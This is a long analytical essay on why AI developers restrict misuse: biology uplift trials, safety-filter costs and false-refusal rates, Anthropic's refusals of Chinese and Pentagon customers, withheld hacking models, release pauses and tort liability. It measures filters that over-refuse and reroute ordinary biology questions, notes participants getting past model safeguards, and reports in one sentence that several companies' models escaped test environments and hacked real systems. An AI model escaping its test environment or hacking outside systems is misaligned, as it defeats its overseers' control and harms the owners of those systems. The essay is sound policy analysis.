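Models help much more when the whole task takes place on a screen. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and solved design problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also answered four of the sets of questions, without models and with 15 to 30 minutes a question, and novices with models beat them on three. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

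| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with a model, compared with the internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | 8 | Basic laboratory procedures | No sign of uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | A written plan | 2.53 times the score (Opus 4) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Questions and design problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |

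The pattern suggests that in 2025 models were much better at supplying knowledge than at replacing hands-on practice. None of the trials resembled a whole attack. The laboratory study came closest to the physical work, but it gave participants a fully equipped laboratory. An attacker would have to get equipment and materials without attracting attention.

### Tests of current models

All of these trials used models from 2025 or earlier. For newer models, developers rely heavily on tests that the model takes by itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Experts averaged 22% on them and GPT-6 Astra scored 56%.

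Astra exceeded OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests of whether it could help a novice. It exceeded one of them, a threshold of 80%, only because OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises Astra's score from 63% to 90%. This is sensible for a safety test, because a model may refuse a question that it could answer, but it makes 90% the highest plausible score rather than the best estimate. OpenAI also thinks that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and says that laboratory studies could still change its conclusion.

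The research group Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that models quickly approach perfect scores on most published tests of this kind, and that it is hard to tell what this means for actual risk. When a model takes a test alone, there is no comparison group, so the score doesn't measure uplift.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated its most capable model, Claude Mythos 5, as able to help people make known weapons but not new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. After the next version came out, a review by MCNAIR urged Anthropic to run more trials with people and get independent assessments of the risk. That seems right, since Anthropic currently makes the judgment itself and would bear the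 cost of a stricter one.

### How the filter works

The filter is a separate model that reads the user's requests and the main model's answers, and stops the exchange if the content falls within a defined hazardous area. Anthropic trains it to distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones using artificial examples of both. The filter is meant to prevent sustained help through a long process, and Anthropic does not try to block every fact that anyone could look up.

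Apart from false refusals, the main drawback of such a filter is the computing power that the second model needs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it but needed a lot of computing power and refused too much. The next version needed 23.7% more computing than using no filter. In Anthropic's test on 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

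The design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* needs much less computing. A small, fast filter screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger filter. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic and used one fortieth as much computing as a simpler filter that Anthropic used for comparison. If that simpler filter needed about as much computing as the 2025 version, the new design adds only about 0.6% to the computing required.

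The imaginary developer with a million subscribers can use these figures in the break-even rule. Suppose it spends $5 million a month on computing, each subscriber has 20 conversations a month, and one false refusal in twenty makes a subscriber cancel, as in the fraud example.

| Cost in the first year | 2025 version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| *F*: extra computing | $14.2 million | $0.4 million |
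| *L*: fees lost from legitimate customers | $3.0 million | $0.4 million |
| *M*: fees lost from misusers | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Total | about $17.2 million | about $0.7 million |

Suppose also that the company is worth $2.4 billion, or 20 times its yearly revenue, and that an attack traced to its model would destroy it. The 2025 version then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by at least one in 140. That is a large reduction to expect from a filter, given that no such attack has ever happened. The newer version needs to lower the chance by only about one in 3,200.

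A filter can be worth its cost to the public even if it reduces the risk by much less than the company would require. If an attack did $1 trillion of harm, the 2025 version would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of an attack by one in 58,000, and the newer version if it lowered it by about one in 1.3 million. The company would require a larger reduction because it can't lose more than it is worth, which here is 0.24% of the harm. A purely profit-seeking developer could therefore reject a filter that almost everyone else would want it to have. Cheaper filters reduce the range of cases where this happens, without any change in the law.

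### The rules that switched the filters on

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, requires stronger safeguards, such as filters, when a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability or when the company has not established that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these safeguards, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that it did not.

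Under OpenAI's similar document, the Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI executives expected some successors of o3 to reach that level. ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI treated as High, again as a precaution, and GPT-6 Astra has the same rating.

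Bengio and colleagues note that several other companies also released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, though most such efforts remain voluntary. A company that writes its own thresholds can also reinterpret them. Anthropic used that freedom to add a filter that the planning trial alone would not have required, but a company under more commercial pressure could use it to leave a filter out.

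Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This figure is a poor guide to how well Anthropic's filter works, because Opus 4 came out halfway through the study and only 11% of participants used it. It does suggest that the other models' safeguards did little to stop people who used several models at once.

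### Biologists and the weaker model

In 2026 Anthropic began rerouting some biology questions that set off its filter instead of refusing them. Claude Fable 5, the version of its leading model that anyone can buy, may pass such a question to an older, weaker model. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions was rerouted. According to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, Fable 5.1 does the same, passing these questions to Claude Opus 5. Rerouting probably keeps some customers who would leave after a flat refusal, but biologists who pay for the best model still have a reason to object when they get a different one.

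The average rate of false refusals understates the burden on people who ask about biology. If one conversation in 200 is about biology and all the false refusals fall on those, a rate of 0.05% across all traffic means that the filter wrongly stops 10% of biology conversations. At 0.38%, it would stop 76%. Anthropic took its 2025 sample from ordinary users of its chat service, so the sample shows little about how often the filter interrupts a drug company. The published rates also may not apply to Fable's broader filter.

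The filters can interrupt valuable work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. That procedure belongs to molecular cloning, a family of techniques that the novices in the Active Site trial had to learn as one step towards making a virus, so a filter can't separate useful biology from dangerous biology by the technique alone.

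Both companies therefore make exceptions. From the start, Anthropic let some users work with models without the filter. It now sells Mythos 5.1 only to vetted organisations, and OpenAI offers a life-sciences model to approved companies. These exceptions solve the problem for a large laboratory with a compliance department, but they are less useful to a graduate student who needs an answer the same day.

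There is little evidence that the filters have driven customers away. Neither company seems to have published figures on cancellations by biologists, and Mowshowitz still thought Fable was very obviously the best model apart from its restrictions. People who can't get an equally good model elsewhere may complain but keep paying. *L* could rise quickly if a competitor offered an equally good model with a looser filter.

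### Developers that did less

Some developers have looked harder for the problem than others. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) compared seven companies and found that only Anthropic had published a trial of whether its model helped people plan a biological attack. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. A company can install a filter without such a trial, as OpenAI did. But if a rule ties safeguards to test results, a developer that runs weak tests is less likely to find a reason to spend money on safeguards.

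Open-weight models are a more lasting problem, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter. The models in the published trials date from mid-2025 or earlier. If open-weight developers are about a year behind the leaders, anyone can now download a model roughly as capable as the ones that more than doubled the planning scores.

This also changes the baseline for measuring the uplift from a single company's model. The trials compare a model with the internet, and Anthropic says its safeguards are meant to stop help beyond what is possible without large language models. But an attacker in late 2026 can combine the internet with a downloaded model. If an open-weight model alone would have raised the planning score to 55%, Opus 4's score of 63% would represent an uplift of 1.15 instead of 2.53. A filter on a hosted model protects the public only to the extent that the model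 is better than the best unfiltered one.

Hosted models are still ahead of open ones, and the laboratory results suggest that this matters, since novices lost weeks of work because of older models' mistakes about DNA. A filter on the best models therefore probably delays an attacker, which gives others time to strengthen defences that don't depend on AI developers. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. The analysts think that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to be deterred. Chatbot filters are part of the first approach and would do little against a state with its own scientists and copy of an open model.

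### Why developers acted before an attack

A developer that filters out help with biological weapons risks much less revenue than the companies in the earlier cases. Hardly anyone pays for a chatbot in order to build a weapon, and legitimate demand for the blocked help is small compared with a general chatbot's business. Meta, by contrast, risked billions of dollars by turning away suspicious advertisers.

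A biological weapon could also harm the developer's own decision-makers, whereas a fake nude of a stranger injures no one at the company whose model produced it. Anthropic points out that a virus could spread far beyond its initial target. If it did, the developer's staff, their families and its customers would all be at risk. Part of the harm is therefore not an externality, and the company has a reason to prevent it even if no court ever makes it pay.

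A large attack would also be easier to trace than a phishing email. Investigators would have strong reason to search the attacker's devices and demand his chat records. If they found that the developer's model had helped him, the developer could be put out of business by lawsuits for more than it could pay, a ban on its products or the loss of its business customers. For fraud, *s* is normally close to zero, but after a biological attack it might quickly reach the most the company could pay.

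Developers may also have self-interested reasons. Warnings that a model is dangerous also advertise how capable it is. In *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (Portside, 2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina asks whether the recent alarm is accurate, a ploy to raise valuations before companies sell shares, or a distraction from other complaints about AI. She suspects the truth is somewhere in between. Publicity alone doesn't convincingly explain the filters, because a company can issue warnings without adding 23.7% to its computing bill. But publicity may explain why companies talk so much more about biological weapons than about fraud, which already has victims.

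In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and stresses that no law required Anthropic to act. That such research could support a weapon does not prove that anyone was building one. The cases also involved trained scientists, while most of the trials studied novices, so the cases are little help in judging whether the novices' results predict who will actually try.

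### The case against the filters

Many scientists think that existing precautions are sufficient, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). The trials give this view some support, since models did not significantly increase the number of novices who completed the laboratory tasks, and every plan in Anthropic's 2025 trial had critical failures. On this view, the hard part of making a weapon is the physical work, and the filters obstruct honest biologists to withhold information that wouldn't be enough to make one.

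Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak defence because the simplest route to causing harm needs only basic laboratory skills. They and their co-authors at SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, have about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

The Active Site trial does not fully support either side. Five of the 76 novices who had only the internet completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience does not stop everyone. But the other 71 failed, and the five who succeeded did so without a model's help. The sceptics' evidence is also becoming outdated, because it comes from models whose wrong advice newer ones no longer give.

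Even someone who thinks the danger is remote should probably accept a cheap and narrow filter. With the invented figures, the newer version is worth its cost to the public if it prevents one attack in 1.3 million years. The objection that the danger is remote is much stronger against a broad filter. If rerouting biology questions slowed useful research by $100 million a year, the filter would have to lower the yearly chance of an attack by about one in 10,000 to be worth it, and nobody can show from the existing trials that it does. Anthropic has published how often its filters stop ordinary users. Publishing the same figure for working biologists would show which calculation is closer to the truth.

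## Refused customers and models withheld from sale

A filter that blocks help with biological weapons costs a developer almost no paying customers. A developer loses more money when it refuses to serve a government or a whole country's companies, or keeps a new model off the market. Most of the documented cases involve Anthropic, which cites them as evidence of its principles, so it is worth checking what else the company stood to gain from each.

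### Companies controlled from China

Anthropic had long refused customers in China, but Chinese companies were still using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic therefore stopped serving any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from a country it doesn't serve. The Decoder reported that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba could be among those affected. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called this the first public move by a major US AI company to exclude customers because of who owns them.

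Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It feared these companies would use Claude to build military tools, or train competing models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation.

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive had given the Financial Times an estimate of the revenue lost by blocking those sales. TRT World put the possible loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's revenue was running at $9 billion a year by the end of 2025, according to *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a profile on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. A loss of $300 million a year would have been about 3% of that.

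By the break-even rule, this was a bad deal for Anthropic. Most people at a Chinese-owned company would have used Claude for ordinary work such as programming, so nearly all the lost revenue came from legitimate customers (*L*). The share of harm Anthropic would pay for (*s*) was close to zero, because no court was likely to make it compensate the victims of a foreign army or spy agency.

But Anthropic also stood to gain from the rule. A competitor can take Anthropic's customers by training a model on Claude's answers, so preventing this practice, called distillation, protects Anthropic's business. Anthropic may also have given up a market that it was going to lose anyway. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), the company warns in its prospectus that future US rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China.

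Outsiders may have gained less. The three large companies all make their own models, and anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen, so a Chinese agency without Claude still has good alternatives. An ownership limit is also easy to evade, for example by reducing a stake from 51% to 49%.

### Two uses refused to the Pentagon

The US military began using Claude in 2024, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision.

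In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, ordered Pentagon officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), citing a court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February. Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating a $200 million contract, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

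Besides ending that contract, President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Urwin (2026) called the designation unprecedented for an American company. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

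The formal letter was narrower than the announcements. *A statement from Dario Amodei* told customers that the letter covered only work done with Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, so the vast majority of them were unaffected.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

| 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocks the penalties, because they probably violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process |
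| 8 April | D.C. Circuit (federal appeals court) | Refuses to suspend the designation under the second law while the case continues |
| 27 August | Federal district court, California | Largely sides with Anthropic and finds that the government retaliated against it |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the second law by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin in California called the government's evidence for the penalties "slim", while the majority in the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Both rulings can stand because the courts reviewed different decisions, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

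Anthropic has asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and they had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects them to agree because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast.

### Who decides what counts as misuse

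The dispute is over whether the two refused uses are misuse. S&P Global reported that the Pentagon said it could not let a private company dictate how the military uses its tools in a national security emergency. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may decline the government's business, but that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for military operations when it keeps control over lawful uses. On this view, lawmakers, courts and commanders decide whom the state may watch or attack, rather than Amodei, whom voters can't remove as they can a president.

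The case for Anthropic is that a lawful use can still harm people. In January, people used Grok to make nudified images of women in some places where such images were legal, and the women were still harmed. Surveillance law also developed when officials could read only a limited number of messages and had to choose whom to watch. A model that can read everyone's messages removes that limit without any change in the law.

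The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose. If that is true, Anthropic's exceptions neither blocked a planned operation nor protected anyone from one. The two sides were arguing about who would decide how Claude could be used if the Pentagon's intentions changed.

The exceptions were also narrow. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* supported every other lawful use of AI for national security. That includes surveillance of people outside the United States, who are also third parties.

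### What the refusal cost

During the dispute, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion a few months later, according to Particle News. The $200 million contract equaled 1.4% of the February figure. If the growth took four months, Anthropic added more than $200 million of annualized revenue a day on average.

Those figures can't show what Anthropic would have sold without the dispute. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and said that customers might delay purchases, cancel them or demand extra protection in their contracts. At February's revenue level, losing 2% of revenue to such reactions would have cost Anthropic $280 million a year, more than the whole contract was worth.

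By mid-June, the Pentagon had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and said it would no longer depend on a single supplier (Fortune, 2026). At the time, Anthropic was also arguing in Washington against export controls on its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic warned more broadly in its prospectus that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business (Business Standard, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026).

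The break-even rule does not include such retaliation. In the earlier cases, governments gave developers a reason to restrict misuse by threatening fines or blocking a product. In this case, a government punished a developer for a restriction. Because it was both a customer and a regulator, it could impose losses much larger than the amount it spent on the developer's products.

### A hacking model for invited customers

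Finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so a developer may choose its customers instead of filtering their questions.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, the first time it had publicly called a model too dangerous to release widely. Fortune (2026) reported that the company offered the model only by invitation, for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei worked there, because it worried that people would use the model to write convincing fake text.

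Neither company seems to have published what such a policy cost it. Investors still raised their valuation of Anthropic from about $380 billion when it announced Glasswing to about $965 billion in a later funding round, Particle News reported. Rapid growth in sales of its other models probably explains most of the increase.

An invitation list excludes many honest people, such as a security worker at a small hospital. Verified access, which OpenAI uses for security workers, lets in more of them. The developer checks who a customer is and why she needs the model, then accepts requests from her that it would refuse from others. This keeps some customers who would otherwise leave, but the developer has to pay for the checks and watch for criminals who steal or rent verified accounts.

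Suppose 10,000 of the imaginary developer's subscribers work in security, and half of them would cancel if a filter kept blocking their work. If each pays $10 a month, the developer would lose $50,000 a month. Verifying all 10,000 at $20 each would cost $200,000, which the developer would recover in four months. If they each pay $200 a month for a professional product, the developer would recover the cost in six days. Verified access therefore suits expensive products for companies better than cheap ones for the public.

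### The pause on new models

On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several kinds of delay, which some headlines conflated. The delay aimed at misuse was a pause on the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The pause had already begun and will last until Anthropic improves its "misuse classifiers", the filters that detect harmful requests. Amodei explained that the filters were not yet good enough for more capable models (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

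Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to use the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how the models themselves behave. Preventing theft also helps prevent misuse, because a thief could run a stolen model without filters, as users can with an open-weight model. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

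*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that existing models stay on sale, so Anthropic loses only the revenue that new models would have added. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that loss. 虎嗅网 put the company's revenue at more than $60 billion a year by September. If new models would have raised that by 5%, each month of the pause costs at least $250 million, which is more than the value of the Pentagon contract.

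Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company had been listed for only 11 days and had hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion. At that valuation, a 7% rise is worth $140 billion, hundreds of times the assumed monthly loss.

The morning's trading does not show that the pause paid for itself. Over the preceding weekend, rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption, and some investors may have been buying because they believed its technology was further ahead than they had thought. One morning of trading also does not show what a company would lose by holding back models for a year.

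Rivals had already praised the general idea in September, when Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, but none of these replies included a commitment to withhold a product. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI has since come out in favour of pacing too.

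### Scarce computers, publicity and large customers

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, for its mission. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, he listed the delay of Mythos, the Pentagon dispute and the refusal to sell to Chinese companies among decisions that were "very costly to us commercially". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of these decisions.

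A shortage of computing power may make developers more willing to refuse customers. A developer that can't serve everyone loses little by refusing one customer, because it can sell the same capacity to another. By mid-2026 demand for Claude had strained Anthropic's supply of computing power, and the company was renting a large data centre tied to Musk's companies. Restricting Mythos to invited organisations also limited the number of people using it.

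Limited computing capacity doesn't explain the Pentagon dispute well. A company that only wanted to free some computers could have let the contract lapse, without a public quarrel and two lawsuits. Nor does it fit well with November, when Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety work, including some from the inference team, which runs finished models for customers. A company mainly worried about serving its customers would have kept those people where they were.

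Publicity is a more plausible motive. Fortune suggested in April that withholding Mythos could benefit Anthropic before a share sale. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the sale raised a record $81 billion. 虎嗅网 describes critics who think the company talks about principles while it cares about business, and uses safety to squeeze out competitors.

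Amodei argues that a reputation for responsible practices attracts recruits, and he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says other companies then take more interest in the same practices, which he calls a "race to the top". If he is right, restraint benefits the developer somewhat even when *s* is zero.

By November, that reputation was in trouble because several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, where a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them. Anthropic therefore had reason to take visible action, regardless of what it thought of its filters. The pause is thus a good example of pressure from staff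 and their peers, which had little visible influence in the cases of Grok or Meta's advertisements.

Some of these decisions are consistent with a wish to please large customers, but others conflict with it. Businesses provide about 80% of Anthropic's revenue, 虎嗅网 reports, and companies that fear being hacked will prefer a supplier that keeps a hacking model away from hackers. Project Glasswing also gave the chosen organisations early access. The ban on Chinese-controlled companies probably pleased Washington in 2025. But five months later Anthropic defied the Pentagon, knowing that Hegseth had set a deadline. That refusal is the hardest of these decisions to explain by commercial interest, although Anthropic may not have expected such severe penalties.

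### When a rival sells a similar model

How long a refusal protects outsiders depends on rivals. Suppose the imaginary developer has a model that would bring in an extra $2 million a month and let hackers do $20 million of harm a month. It holds the model back for six months, but after two months a rival starts selling an equally good model with no filter. If every hacker uses the rival's model, holding back prevents $40 million of harm, all in the first two months. The last four months cost the developer $8 million and prevent no harm.

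The result is better if defenders spend the two months repairing flaws. Suppose the model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and invited organisations repair 300 a month. When the rival's model arrives, 400 are left. If harm falls in proportion to the number of flaws, hackers do $8 million of damage a month instead of $20 million, whichever model they use. Programmers keep adding new flaws and many people install repairs late, so the real benefit would be smaller and would fade. But it would outlast the developer's lead, which is the best argument for giving a hacking model to defenders first instead of withholding it from everyone.

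Anthropic's lead over its rivals may have been short. It restricted Mythos Preview in April. Johnson reports that during the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems. Although this was the models' own misbehaviour, it shows that several companies had models capable of serious hacking within months of Anthropic's decision. Those models may not all have matched Mythos.

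When a developer refuses to help with surveillance, the potential targets get nothing comparable to a software repair. If the Pentagon's other suppliers accepted the "any lawful use" term, Anthropic's refusal delayed the uses it had forbidden only until the department switched models, which it had mostly done in about three months. The delay could still help if Congress or the courts used it to set their own limits.

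Competition also affects how much restraint a company will promise. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has proposed that all developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Acting on its own, Anthropic is trying out a wait of 14 days, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long. This rule concerns the speed of AI progress more than misuse.

Developers can also weaken their voluntary promises. Calvin pointed out that the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy no longer commits the company to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

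Amodei proposes legislation to address competitive pressure. He suggests that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when developers must pause. He prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power because pauses reward companies for making their models safer. A rule for every American developer would remove the fear of losing customers to domestic competitors. But it would not bind developers abroad, and Anthropic itself warns investors that stricter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated countries grow faster.

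## Liability for what a user does with a model

A developer can drop a voluntary restriction at any time, but a court can order it to pay a victim regardless of its policies. Courts do this mainly through tort law, which covers injuries that don't arise from a broken contract. A third party has no contract with the developer, so she usually has only a tort claim unless legislators have given her a better claim, as Minnesota's did. No court seems to have made an AI developer compensate a third party for a customer's misuse yet, but dozens of people are now asking American courts to do so.

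### What a victim has to prove

Ramakrishnan (2026), a professor at Yale Law School, concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The victim has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and a user's deliberate wrongdoing complicates most of these.

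Duty means that the law required the developer to take care not to injure her. People owe this duty to almost anyone they could foreseeably injure physically, but judges limit it where ordinary business would otherwise become too risky. For example, a car dealer needn't check whether customers have driving licences, even though some will drive badly. Judges recognise a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, which is a serious obstacle for many of the victims in the earlier cases. A grandmother who pays a scammer loses only money, and the harm to Guistolise was mostly fear and humiliation.

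Breach means that the developer took less care than was reasonable. Economists usually take this to mean omitting a precaution that costs less than the harm it would probably prevent. In the invented nudification example, the filter cost $200,000 a month, including running costs and lost legitimate customers, and prevented $50 million of harm. A court could easily find a developer careless for omitting it, since it would not count lost revenue from misusers as a cost of the filter. The strict fraud filter is a harder case, because it blocked more than five honest messages for every fraudulent one.

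To prove causation, the victim first has to show that she would have escaped the harm if the developer had been careful. Displacement and uplift therefore matter in court as well as in economics. If the user would have made the same picture with a free tool, the developer can argue that the harm would have happened anyway.

She also has to show that the user's decision to harm her did not break the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and her injury. Courts once tended to treat a deliberate crime as a new cause that released everyone who had acted earlier from liability. Modern American courts more often ask whether the crime was one of the risks that made the earlier conduct careless. Under this test, a developer has a strong defence if its general chatbot helped a burglar with his spelling, but a weak one if it offers a "Spicy Mode" and lets people apply it to photographs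 of strangers.

Damage means a loss that the law recognises, and a reader who believed an invented journalist has probably suffered none.

Proving breach is expensive because the company holds the evidence. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when the model has clearly malfunctioned, for instance by urging a child to commit suicide. This would help victims of misuse less, since a model that does what a misuser asks may be working as designed.

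### Liability without fault

Minnesota's law imposes strict liability, so a provider can owe money even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan argues that a general rule of this kind would produce results that almost every court would reject. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empties it. Under the general rule, the developer would have to pay for the theft because it would not have happened without the lessons.

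A narrower rule covers only abnormally dangerous activities. American courts have generally refused to apply it to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them, reasoning that the danger of a gun comes from its improper use, not its sale. The latest Restatement, a summary of tort law that many judges follow, also excludes any activity in common use. An ability that only one developer's model has today may be common within a year or two, so the rule could stop applying just as the danger spreads.

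Legislators could ignore both limits, but they would still have to list the abilities that count. Designing a new pathogen clearly belongs on the list, but finding flaws in complicated software is much harder to classify, because the same ability helps defenders repair them. Ramakrishnan thinks that anyone drawing the line would have to weigh risks against benefits, as courts already do in negligence cases.

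Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, in some versions without proof of carelessness. A victim could argue that an image editor without a filter has a defective design. But no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. The law also usually requires a commercial sale, so it may not reach a developer that gives away an open-weight model. The AI LEAD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal rules based on product liability.

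### Section 230 and other people's content

Even a victim who can prove all this may face a defense under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. In September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a proposed class action over cryptocurrency scams under Section 230, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs said that Google had advertised its app store as safe while it contained many scam apps. The judge allowed them to amend their claims.

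Other people had made those apps, and it is unsettled whether the statute also protects a company when its own model generates the text or pictures. The statute protects a company only from liability for information that somebody else provided, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information as a provider of it. When a man asks Grok to undress a woman in a photograph, he supplies the photograph and the idea, but the model generates the naked body. On an ordinary reading, xAI is at least partly responsible for the picture. A chatbot that only translates a scammer's message is closer to a website that carries it, so courts may protect some uses of a model and not others.

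Copyright claims are easier to bring. Section 230 does not apply to intellectual property claims, and the owner of a registered work can seek up to $150,000 for a wilful infringement without proving any loss. A studio can therefore threaten a large claim if a model copies its cartoon character. A woman whose face appears in a fake nude has to show how the picture harmed her, and she may not own the copyright in the original photograph, which normally belongs to the photographer. Many states let celebrities control the commercial use of their likeness, but courts disagree about whether those laws count as intellectual property under Section 230. The stronger threat from copyright owners gives developers a reason to protect cartoon characters before private people.

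### Lawsuits over sexual images

In March 2026 three anonymous plaintiffs sued xAI in California on behalf of everyone in their position. Law360's *Grok Makes Child Abuse Images For XAI's Profit, Victims Say* (2026) reports that they allege the company knowingly served people who turned ordinary photographs of children into sexual abuse material, and that it made explicit content "part of Grok's DNA". If they can prove the second claim, it will help them show both breach and causation, because a company can hardly argue that a use it invited was unforeseeable.

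The two plaintiffs who joined in July, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, also say that xAI did not share enough information about an alleged perpetrator with the authorities, according to Michigan Public (2026). Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, calls this obstruction of a police investigation. This claim concerns what the company did after the crime, so it does not depend on whether the user's decision broke the chain of causation.

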